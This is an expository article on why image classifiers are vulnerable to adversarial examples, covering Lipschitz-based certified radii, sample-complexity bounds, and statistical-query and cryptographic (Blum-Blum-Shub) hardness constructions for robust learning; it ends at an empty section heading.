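# Computational hardness and the law of robustness as explanations of adversarial vulnerability

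## What are adversarial examples, and what could explain them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answers through layers of simple arithmetic that use many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm works through a collection of inputs with their correct labels, called the training data, and adjusts the parameters step by step until the network's answers agree with the labels.

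*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the systematic study of adversarial examples to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade trained classifiers with small changes to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the phenomenon. Defences have improved, but the weakness remains, and two theoretical explanations suggest that it is more than a temporary engineering fault. The first, computational hardness, is that robust classifiers may exist but take too much computation to find. The second, the law of robustness, is that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than merely to fit it.

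The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The new image looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

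The direction of each change came from the gradient, which gives how fast the classifier's error grows as each number in the input rises. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect by considering a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, whose weights have average size w. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·w·n. No single input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with n, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so training on it gives little protection against attack. A digit-reading network trained on randomly disturbed images still misread 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for one trained without the noise.

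### Measuring robustness

The perturbation radius is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm, which is a rule that gives the size of a change as one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius is meaningless without its norm because the same change can have different sizes in different norms. For an image of 150,000 numbers, a change of 0.007 to each has size 0.007 in ℓ∞ and about 2.7 in ℓ2.

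*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) defines the robust loss of a classifier f at an input x with correct label y as 1 if some change z of size at most ε gives f(x + z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. A classifier is robust if its average robust loss is close to zero, which means that it classifies almost all inputs correctly under every change of size at most ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every such change. In practice, researchers estimate it by running the strongest attacks they have and counting the inputs that are still classified correctly. This estimate may be too high, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Exact checking is rarely feasible, because deciding whether an adversarial example exists near a given input is NP-complete for common networks, and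 no known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

Adversarial training means training on attacked versions of the data so that the model learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form, which cut a digit-reading network's error from 89.4% to 17.9% against the one-step attack they trained on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one problem with two parts:

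min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + z, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters and L for the training loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization by searching for the most damaging change to the input, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the resulting loss low. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by repeatedly taking a small step that raises the loss and moving the input back inside the radius if it had left. This search can miss the worst change, so the trained network is not guaranteed to be robust within the radius.

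Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 46% accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, the most robust of which reaches 75.28% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

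### From a Lipschitz constant to a guaranteed radius

A guarantee against every attack has to be based on a property of the classifier itself. The simplest such property is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. For a function F, it is the smallest L such that ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′, and a small L means the function is smooth. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The constant has to apply to these scores, because the label jumps between classes.

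Call the gap between the top score and the runner-up the margin, m, and suppose an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance r. The list of scores then moves by at most L·r. To change the label the attacker must close the gap, and the shortest way is to lower the top score by m/2 while raising the runner-up by m/2. That is a movement of √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. As long as L·r is smaller than this, the label cannot change, so the guaranteed radius is

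r = m / (L√2).

With scores of 5 for "panda" and 3 for "gibbon", the margin is 2. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, no change to the input shorter than 1.41 can alter the answer. If L is 100, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.014. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this link between margin and Lipschitz constant to certify large networks with little computation.

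Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. By the formula, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least about 100. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which guaranteed robustness within a radius of about 0.24. A large margin therefore indicates robustness only if L is known to be small.

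Under this formula, a small L guarantees robustness wherever the margin is large enough. A large L removes that guarantee but does not prove that an attack exists, because the function may be steep only far from any real input. The guarantee also applies to wrong predictions. If a network confidently classifies a panda as a gibbon, the formula guarantees that no perturbation within a certain radius will change that answer.

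### Five possible explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn set out four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable. Six months later Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added a case that the original list had missed, the last one here:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding one takes too much training data.
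3. A moderate amount of data is enough, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. An efficient way to find one exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.
5. A robust classifier exists, but no efficient program can evaluate it: even with its full definition in hand, working out its answer for a single input would take too long.

An algorithm is called "efficient" here if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) sort learning tasks into five "worlds" along the same lines, but they warn that polynomial running time is a coarse measure of what a computer can do in practice.

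One possible explanation is that no robust classifier exists. An impossibility proof would settle the matter if its assumptions fitted real data. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) contains such a proof for spaces with concentration of measure, where any set that holds a fixed share of the probability lies a short distance from nearly every point. So for any classifier, if the inputs it gets wrong hold even a small constant share of the probability, almost every input is close to one of them.

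Measurements on images, however, suggest that robust classification is possible. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in four standard datasets are 3 to 7 times the usual attack radius apart. When that distance exceeds twice the radius, the regions an attacker can reach from two classes do not overlap, so some classifier can label every image in those regions correctly. This result covers only the images in the datasets, which may be cleaner than real-world images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates the effect of concentration directly and finds that it would still allow robustness above 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at an attack radius of 8/255.

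*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data pack much of their probability into regions of small volume. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that such packing breaks the assumptions of the impossibility proofs but does not guarantee a robust classifier, since the regions of different classes must also lie apart. Whether they do has to be measured, and the measurements so far favour the existence of a robust classifier.

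Classifiers may be vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are trained on too little data to become robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that robust learning can need many more training examples than ordinary learning. In the paper's model, the data form two bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d.

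Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built a more extreme case. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and an arbitrary lookup table maps these to the label. One more coordinate, with a tiny value, also reveals the label. An ordinary learner uses the tiny coordinate and is always right. An attacker can erase it, so a robust learner has to learn the table, whose length doubles with every added ±1 coordinate. If the training set covers no more than one table entry in 64, every learner's robust accuracy stays below 51% on average. In experiments on real images, Prach and Lampert also found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance.

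The strongest evidence against a data shortage as the explanation comes from a recent proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026). They showed that, in the worst case over a class of classifiers, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The amount of data depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. A month earlier, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) had proved a bound linear in the VC dimension, where the best previous one was exponential.

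These theorems do not contradict the lookup-table example, because they compare ordinary and robust learning within one class. In Prach and Lampert's task, the ordinary classifier comes from a tiny class (classifiers that read one coordinate) and the robust one from an enormous class (all possible tables). Whether the theorems are relevant to photographs therefore depends on whether robust classifiers for photographs belong to a class of manageable size. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argued that they probably do, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, and natural assumptions about how images arise keep that logarithm moderate.

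One possible explanation is that robust classifiers exist but take too much computation to find. Results about sample size don't limit running time. The method of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn compares every candidate classifier, and the basic procedure of Hanneke and Shaeiri trains a model on every subset of the data, which means 2ᵐ models for m examples. Showing computational hardness requires a task where a robust classifier exists and a moderate amount of data is enough to identify it, but every efficient learner provably fails. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed such a task for a broad but restricted family of learning algorithms. For photographs, the failure of the methods tried so far is weak evidence of hardness, because they would also fail if an efficient algorithm existed but nobody had found it.

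**A robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to evaluate.** The evidence for this would be a proof that no efficient program can label the altered inputs, however much time went into preparing it. Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks of this kind in which ordinary classification stays easy. For everyday images, human vision seems to be both robust and fast, which is evidence against this possibility and against the possibility that no robust classifier exists.

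Steady progress would support the **missing algorithm** explanation. The rise in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 75% is real progress, but it is less clear how to interpret it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% through better synthetic training images, better-chosen model and dataset sizes, and more computation, so the gain reflects data as much as method. People also failed to recognise many of the altered images that its best network got wrong. Some attacks within the permitted radius evidently make the image unrecognisable, so 100% is the wrong target. The same work puts the ceiling near 90%. Brau and colleagues report that, on its fitted trend, closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, against somewhat more than 10²¹ for the existing model. That forecast applies to one family of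 methods, and a better algorithm could overturn it unless a proof of hardness showed that no such algorithm exists.

### Where the two explanations belong

The hardness argument supports the third possibility on the list. Under this argument, a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, but finding it is computationally hard.

The law of robustness matches only a restricted version of the first possibility, in which no robust classifier exists among models of the size the engineer has chosen to search. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, under certain conditions, a model with too few parameters that fits noisy data too closely must have a large Lipschitz constant. They also describe a smooth function that fits n examples of dimension d exactly with about n·d parameters. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness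 May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, had already given tasks in which every classifier from a simple family is vulnerable while more complex ones are robust. In some of these tasks, a robust classifier must be exponentially more complex. The smooth function in Bubeck and Sellke is large, but its size grows only polynomially with n and d, so it still counts as efficient to evaluate.

"Robust" also has a weaker meaning in the law than in the rest of the list, because a large Lipschitz constant removes a guarantee but does not by itself produce an adversarial example. The two explanations can both be true of the same task. Even with enough parameters to remove the obstacle that the law describes, finding good values for them could still be intractable.

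## Can a robust classifier exist that no efficient algorithm can find?

Computation can be the obstacle to robustness only when there is enough data to learn a robust classifier. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of examples a robust learner needs, though not on the time it needs. They also proved that a broad class of learning algorithms needs exponentially many steps on a particular task.

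### How many examples are enough

Suppose a learner has a finite family F of candidate classifiers and n examples of each class. For every candidate, it measures the robust error, meaning the average robust loss, on each class's examples and keeps the higher of the two figures. It then outputs the candidate with the lowest figure. This procedure is robust empirical risk minimization, and adversarial training is a practical approximation to it. If some candidate has a true robust error of at most δ, then with probability at least 2/3 the output has a robust error of at most δ + δ′, as long as n is at least of the order of

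(δ + δ′) / δ′² · log |F|.

Suppose one candidate is perfect (δ = 0) and the learner accepts an error of 1% (δ′ = 0.01). A bad candidate errs on more than 1% of some class, so it classifies n examples of that class correctly with probability below 0.99ⁿ. The chance that at least one bad candidate makes no mistakes on n examples per class is therefore below |F| · 0.99ⁿ. For a family of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, this drops below 1/3 at about 69,100 examples per class. Because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of |F|, doubling the family adds only 69 per class. But it doubles the work of a learner that checks the candidates one by one, which is already infeasible for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) candidates.

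When even the best candidate makes some errors, the learner has to compare error rates. The Chernoff bound limits how far an average over independent examples strays from its true value. It implies that, for all candidates at once, the measured error differs from the true error p by at most the order of √(p · log |F| / n). With the stated n, the best candidate's measured error is at most δ + δ′/2, and every candidate whose true error exceeds δ + δ′ has a higher measured error than that, so the learner never picks one of them.

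Many natural families are continuous, so Bubeck and colleagues instead count representatives, a finite set of data distributions chosen so that every distribution in the family is close to one of them. The guarantee then holds for a slightly smaller radius. If a neural network generates each class's inputs from random numbers, the logarithm of the number of representatives grows roughly as the network's number of weights times its number of layers. For the two-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues, where robust learning needs at least about √d examples, on the order of d examples are enough by the theorem.

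Degwekar and colleagues summarize the theorem as proving that robustness increases the data needed by at most a factor linear in the dimension. That holds only if the family is at most exponentially large. Prach and Lampert's lookup tables form a far larger family, because j coordinates of ±1 allow 2^(2^j) tables, and the logarithm of that number grows exponentially with j.

The formula gives no bound for an infinite family with no small set of representatives, and the procedure itself can fail on such a family. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) contains a family of VC dimension 1 for which any learner that must output a member of the family can fail, however many examples it gets. A majority vote solves the problem. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* runs the minimization on many random resamples of the data and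 lets the resulting classifiers vote. Each may be wrong at some altered version of a typical input, but they tend to be wrong at different versions, so most votes are right at any one version. Hanneke and Shaeiri analyse a similar vote by leaving out one example at a time and testing on it. If the family can fit the data robustly, there are at most 60 robust errors across these tests for each unit of VC dimension, however large the dataset.

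The vote can be slow even if each minimization is instantaneous, because some families of VC dimension v require about 2^(v+1) minimizations. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes* proves that, for these families, no learner relying on such minimizations can use fewer, even with unlimited data. For many natural families, such as linear classifiers, a modest number is enough. The whole procedure is then efficient if each minimization is, but this doesn't establish that an efficient algorithm for the minimization exists.

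### The statistical query model

Proving that every efficient algorithm fails is beyond current mathematics, because nobody knows how to derive the hardness of problems with random inputs from standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Bubeck and colleagues instead proved failure for a restricted class of algorithms, those that fit Michael Kearns's statistical query model. In this model, the learner submits a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over the data, accurate to within τ, without seeing any individual examples. The version used here returns a separate average for each class. For example, the learner could query the share of panda photographs in which the left half is brighter than the right.

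Anyone with real data can answer such queries by averaging over a sample. Answering T queries to within a tolerance τ takes roughly T/τ² examples, or about 10,000 per query when τ is 0.01.

The model covers much of machine learning. Gradient descent fits because each step uses a gradient averaged over the data. Bubeck and colleagues also list logistic regression and support vector machines, and *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) adds spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search. Nearest-neighbour classification does not fit, because it compares a new input with individual examples.

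Whether the statistical query model covers stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, depends on batch size and rounding precision. Each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples and rounds the result. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that with large batches and coarse rounding, the method is no more powerful than statistical queries. With small batches and fine rounding, it can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If the rounding precision is 1/1,024, batches of fewer than 128 examples are small enough. This imitation relies on specially designed networks, so there is little reason to expect it in ordinary training, but a lower bound for statistical queries does not automatically apply to every run of stochastic gradient descent.

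A standard example shows how such lower bounds work and how they can mislead. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and its label is whether the number of ones in a secret subset of positions is odd or even. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and the labels from any two of them agree exactly half the time. The answer to a query is therefore almost the same for nearly every subset, so it rules out very few. By a bound presented in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020), a learner with tolerance 0.001 needs more than 10²³ queries. But each labeled example gives a linear equation about the secret subset, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, finds the subset quickly from little more than 100 examples. This method fails if some labels are wrong, and researchers widely believe that the noisy problem has no efficient solution.

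### Separate points with matching moments

The robust learning task starts with two distributions on a line that never produce the same value but are hard to tell apart by averages. The j-th moment of a distribution is the average of the j-th power of its values. The first six moments of the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15.

As a small example, suppose class A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and class B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. The odd moments of both classes are zero by symmetry. Both second moments are 1, since ½·1 + ½·1 = 1 for A and ⅙·3 + ⅙·3 = 1 for B. The fourth moment is 1 for A and ⅙·9 + ⅙·9 = 3 for B.

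| Moment | Gaussian | A: −1, 1 | B: −√3, 0, √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4th | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6th | 15 | 1 | 9 |

The first three moments agree for all three distributions, so any polynomial of degree three or less has the same average under each. Yet the nearest values of A and B, 1 and √3, are 0.73 apart.

These values are the zeros of the Hermite polynomials x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. In general, the zeros of the Hermite polynomial of degree j, with suitable probabilities, match the Gaussian's first 2j − 1 moments. Bubeck and colleagues use degree m for one class and m + 1 for the other, so both classes match at least the first m moments. However, matching more moments brings the values closer together, with a spacing of order 1/√m.

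Their proof needs smooth distributions, so they then blur the values slightly. Each value x becomes √(1 − 1/m²)·x + y/m, where y is a fresh Gaussian sample. The blur has size 1/m, well below the gap of about 1/√m, so the two classes still hardly ever overlap. The first m moments of the blurred value also still match the Gaussian's, because they depend only on the first m moments of x, which match the Gaussian's, and blurring a Gaussian x would give a Gaussian.

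### Hiding the classes in k directions

In one dimension, a simple histogram is enough to tell distributions A and B apart. Bubeck and colleagues hide the difference in a space of d dimensions by picking k perpendicular directions that the learner does not know. Along those directions, the coordinates of a class A input are drawn independently from distribution A, and those of a class B input from B. Along the other d − k directions, both classes are plain Gaussian noise.

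In the small case, an A input and a B input differ by at least 0.73 along every hidden direction. With k hidden directions, the Euclidean distance between them is therefore at least 0.73·√k, which is 0.73 for one direction and 7.3 for a hundred. Anyone who knows the directions can assign an input to the class with the nearer pattern of values. For k = 100, that classifier is right under every perturbation shorter than about 3.66, half the minimum distance between the classes.

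In the full construction, the blur occasionally moves a coordinate out of place, but nearly every input has at least 90% of its hidden coordinates in the right zones. Two such inputs from opposite classes are therefore clearly separated in at least 80% of those coordinates. The guaranteed distance is only of order √(k/m) because the values are about 1/√m apart.

For a learner that doesn't know the directions, almost every query gives the answer that pure Gaussian noise would give. To prove this, Bubeck and colleagues choose a family of possible hidden subspaces whose size is exponential in a power of d, with each subspace nearly perpendicular to all the others. The overlap between two of them, meaning the longest shadow that a unit vector in one casts on the other, is at most d^(−0.49), or about 0.011 for d = 10,000. They then compute a correlation between the data distributions P₁ and P₂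 that belong to two subspaces, relative to the Gaussian density G:

χ = ∫ P₁(x)·P₂(x) / G(x) dx − 1.

They expand this in powers of the overlap and show that the matching moments cancel every term up to order m. With one hidden direction and an overlap of 0.011, the leading factor that remains is about 0.011⁴, or 10⁻⁸, when three moments match, and about 10⁻³⁹ when nineteen match.

If the distributions are this close to uncorrelated, a single query can detect only a tiny fraction of the subspaces. For all the others, the pure-Gaussian answer lies within the tolerance, so the query cannot distinguish among them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries to find one that detects the true subspace. This counting argument comes from a framework in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), which extended Kearns's model from learning to general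 search problems.

The small case is easy to solve. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, note that if the first j moments match and the next one doesn't, an algorithm can find a single hidden direction by computing that next moment from data, using roughly d^(j+1) examples and steps. For class A this is at most about d⁴, which is polynomial, so the problem can be hard only if the number of matched moments grows with d.

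This requirement also limits how robust the hidden classifier can be. Adding hidden directions moves the classes apart but also increases the correlations, and the proof works only while k·log m stays below about m·log d. The ratio k/m is therefore at most about log d / log m. If m = d^γ for a small constant γ, this bound is 1/γ, and the tolerated radius is of the order of √(1/γ).

### A coordinate that reveals the label

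So far the task is hard even without an attacker, whereas real image classifiers do well on unaltered images. Bubeck and colleagues fix this mismatch by adding one coordinate, which equals 0 for every input of one class and a small number ρ for every input of the other. A learner can now ignore the hidden directions and threshold the new coordinate at ρ/2. This linear classifier is always right on unaltered inputs, and standard methods such as logistic regression find it quickly.

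An attacker whose radius exceeds ρ can reset the coordinate and erase the information. If ρ = 0.01, a change of 0.01 to one coordinate is enough, although classifying by the hidden directions would withstand much larger changes. The extra coordinate therefore doesn't help a robust learner, which has to find the hidden directions. Prach and Lampert's lookup-table task uses the same device, but the hidden-direction task needs only on the order of d examples, because the logarithm of the number of subspaces is at most of that order, so the only obstacle to robust learning is computational.

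### What the theorem guarantees

For any sufficiently small constants ρ and γ, the theorem gives a family of tasks in d dimensions with these properties:

- Nearly all inputs have a Euclidean norm of at most the order of √d.
- A linear classifier separates the unaltered classes, and an algorithm can learn it in polynomial time.
- A robust classifier exists for a radius of the order of √(1/γ), and its error is tiny. The order of d examples is enough to identify one with a robust error of 1%.
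- For any radius above ρ, a statistical query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d to learn a classifier with a robust error of 1%. This holds even if the answers are accurate to 2^(−d^c), where c is a small positive number that depends on γ.

Computing answers that accurate would take far more than a polynomial number of examples. The theorem therefore rules out even algorithms with better information than any feasible dataset could provide. These algorithms cannot find a robust classifier that does even slightly better than guessing.

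The radius is small relative to the inputs. If m grows more slowly than any power of d, the radius can grow with the dimension, but the bound then holds only for less accurate answers. In the published version of the paper, Bubeck and colleagues give the radius as (log d)^0.49, while a typical input has a norm of about √d. For d = 150,000, roughly the size of a small colour photograph, these are about 3.4 and 387, ignoring constant factors. The robust classifier therefore tolerates changes of about 1% of the input's norm, and this percentage shrinks as d grows. Bubeck and colleagues left open how large the tolerated radius would have to be before an efficient robust learner must exist.

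The result also holds for the ℓ∞ norm. A Hadamard transform, which spreads each coordinate evenly across all the others, turns a Euclidean distance into an ℓ∞ distance at least as large. The radii stay the same, and the largest coordinate of a typical input grows to the order of √(d·log d).

### Algorithms outside the model

The theorem does not rule out algorithms that use individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues believed their task is hard for these algorithms too, but could not prove it. They argued that nearest-neighbour classification would probably need exponentially many examples, because the distances from a new input to the examples have almost the same distribution for every class. They also pointed out that every known problem with an exponential statistical query bound and a polynomial-time solution involved linear equations over finite fields, such as the equations about secret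 bits, whereas their task uses real numbers.

That second argument is now much weaker, because in 2021 two groups independently found efficient algorithms for very similar real-valued tasks. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, solved the case of a single hidden direction with values of exactly ±1, which is class A of the small example. Any d + 1 inputs x₁, …, x_{d+1} in d dimensions satisfy some linear relation c₁x₁ + … + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0. Each input's coordinate along the hidden direction is +1 or −1, so the coefficients multiplied by these unknown signs also sum to zero. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in a grid of points, recovers the signs, and solving linear equations then gives the direction. Diakonikolas and Kane extended the method to other discrete sets of values.

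The blur prevents Diakonikolas and Kane's method from solving the task of Bubeck and colleagues. Once the hidden values are slightly off, the signs no longer sum exactly to zero, and many wrong combinations fit about as well as the right one. The method tolerates only a blur that is exponentially small in d, and the task's blur, of size 1/m, is far larger. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2024 that the statistical query lower bound needs only the matching moments and holds with or without blur. The bound therefore covers some tasks that an efficient algorithm solves and others for which no efficient algorithm is known.

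There is some independent evidence that blurred tasks are hard. *Continuous LWE* (2020) studies a closely related problem, in which the data form thin parallel layers across one secret direction. An efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case, and much of modern cryptography assumes that no such algorithm exists. The proof does not carry over directly, because the layers have different positions from the Hermite zeros and there is one secret direction instead of k, but it makes the belief of Bubeck and colleagues more plausible. Later constructions, designed around cryptography, rule out every efficient algorithm if their assumptions hold.

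Bubeck and colleagues also acknowledged that they designed the distribution to be hard, and none of this addresses that limit. Nothing suggests that photographs share its structure, which is Gaussian noise with a moment-matched pattern in a few secret directions. The researchers called a similar proof for natural data the most important open question for their thesis, and a difficult one even to state, because there is no agreed mathematical description of natural images.

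## What do the cryptographic constructions add?

The statistical query bound does not cover algorithms that inspect individual examples. In November 2018, Bubeck and colleagues built a second task and proved that no efficient algorithm can learn it robustly if a widely trusted but unproven cryptographic assumption holds.

### One-way functions, pseudorandom generators and trapdoors

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes takes a computer a fraction of a second, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of cryptography would fail without them.

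A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. A trapdoor is secret information that makes a hard problem easy. For example, the product of two large primes is hard to factor unless you already know the primes.

Any pseudorandom generator gives a classification task, which is to tell its outputs from random strings. Suppose the generator turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit outputs. There are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and each has fewer than 2⁴⁶⁹ strings within 100 bit changes of it. So fewer than 2⁹⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about one in two billion, are within 100 bit changes of any output. A classifier that labels an input "generator" whenever some output is within 50 bit changes of it is therefore right on almost every input, even after an attacker changes any 50 bits.

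The share of changed bits that the classifier tolerates stays constant as the strings get longer, whereas the radius in the hidden-direction task shrinks relative to the inputs. But no efficient program can perform this classification, because it would distinguish the generator's output from random bits. The robust classifier for this task therefore takes too long to evaluate. Bubeck and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor to get a robust classifier that is fast to evaluate but hard to find.

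### The Blum-Blum-Shub task

Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published their generator in 1986. It works with remainders after division by N, the product of two large primes p and q that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A number is a square modulo N, or quadratic residue, if it is the remainder of some perfect square. Every square modulo N that is not a multiple of p or q has four square roots modulo N, exactly one of which is also a square modulo N.

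The seed determines a first square, x₀. The generator moves from x₀ to the square root of x₀ that is itself a square, then repeats this step from each new number. At each step it outputs 1 if the new number is odd and 0 if it is even.

For N = 77 = 7 · 11 and x₀ = 4, the square roots of x₀ modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and only 9 is itself a square modulo 77. The next roots are 25, 16 and 4, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0. Anyone who knows the primes p = 7 and q = 11 can find the right root by raising the number to the power (p + 1)/4 modulo p and (q + 1)/4 modulo q. For x₀ = 4 this gives 4² = 2 modulo 7 and 4³ = 9 modulo 11, and the only number below 77 with those two remainders is 9. Without the primes, finding square roots is as hard as factoring N.

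In the classification task, one class consists of random strings, and the other consists of strings made of a random seed followed by the generator's output for that seed. Someone who knows p and q can recompute the output from the seed and compare. If 1,000 bits follow the seed, a random string passes this check with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ordinary learning is easy because, as in the hidden-direction task, an extra coordinate reveals the label until an attacker erases it.

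### Why a successful learner would break the assumption

The Jacobi symbol, which is quick to compute, rules out half of all numbers as squares modulo N. Half of the remaining numbers are squares. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given N but not its factors, can tell these squares from the non-squares noticeably better than by guessing.

Predicting even a single bit of the generator would violate this assumption. Suppose a code-breaker wants to know whether y, which has passed the quick test, is a square. Exactly one of y and N − y is a square, and both have the same square, y². If the generator stands at y², it moves next to whichever of the two is a square. Since N is odd, one of them is odd and the other even, so the next output bit shows which one is the square. For y = 68 and N = 77, the generator stands at 68² = 4 and moves to 9, which is odd. Since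 68 is even, it is not a square.

A learner that only separates the two classes also yields such a predictor. Replacing a generator string's output bits with coin flips, one at a time from the end, produces a random string after 1,000 replacements. If the learned classifier labels genuine strings "generator" 10 percentage points more often than random ones, at least one replacement lowers that rate by at least 0.01 points. The classifier's answers therefore carry some information about the genuine bit at that position. The code-breaker can place y² just before that position and compute all the earlier numbers by squaring, which doesn't require the factors.

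The code-breaker can also make as many training examples as the learner needs from N alone, because repeatedly squaring a random square produces a generator sequence in reverse order. An efficient learner would therefore give an efficient method for recognising squares. Even an advantage of 0.01 points would contradict the assumption, which excludes any advantage that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the problem.

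This argument applies to nearest-neighbour methods and to the lattice algorithms that solve some tasks with large statistical query bounds. Bubeck and colleagues note that robust learning needs only about as many examples as the secret key has bits, so the number of examples is not an obstacle either.

### An attack on the seed

The hardness proof is sound, but Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in the claim that the robust classifier is efficient. If an attacker changes bits of the seed, someone who knows p and q starts from the wrong square and computes an unrelated sequence. About half the output bits then disagree with that sequence, just as they would for a random string.

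The known remedy is to try every set of changed bits. For a 1,000-bit seed, there are 499,500 ways to change two bits, about 10²³ ways to change ten, and about 10⁸⁵ ways to change fifty. The search takes polynomial time only if the number of changed bits stays constant as the strings grow. For larger changes, a robust classifier still exists by the counting argument, but nobody knows whether an efficient one does.

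Degwekar and colleagues connect this gap to an old open problem in cryptanalysis, which is whether the factors of N help at all without the one number that the string gives in full. Bubeck and colleagues accepted the correction in the published version of their paper, along with the proposed repair, which is to protect the strings with an error-correcting code.

### Repairing the task with error-correcting codes

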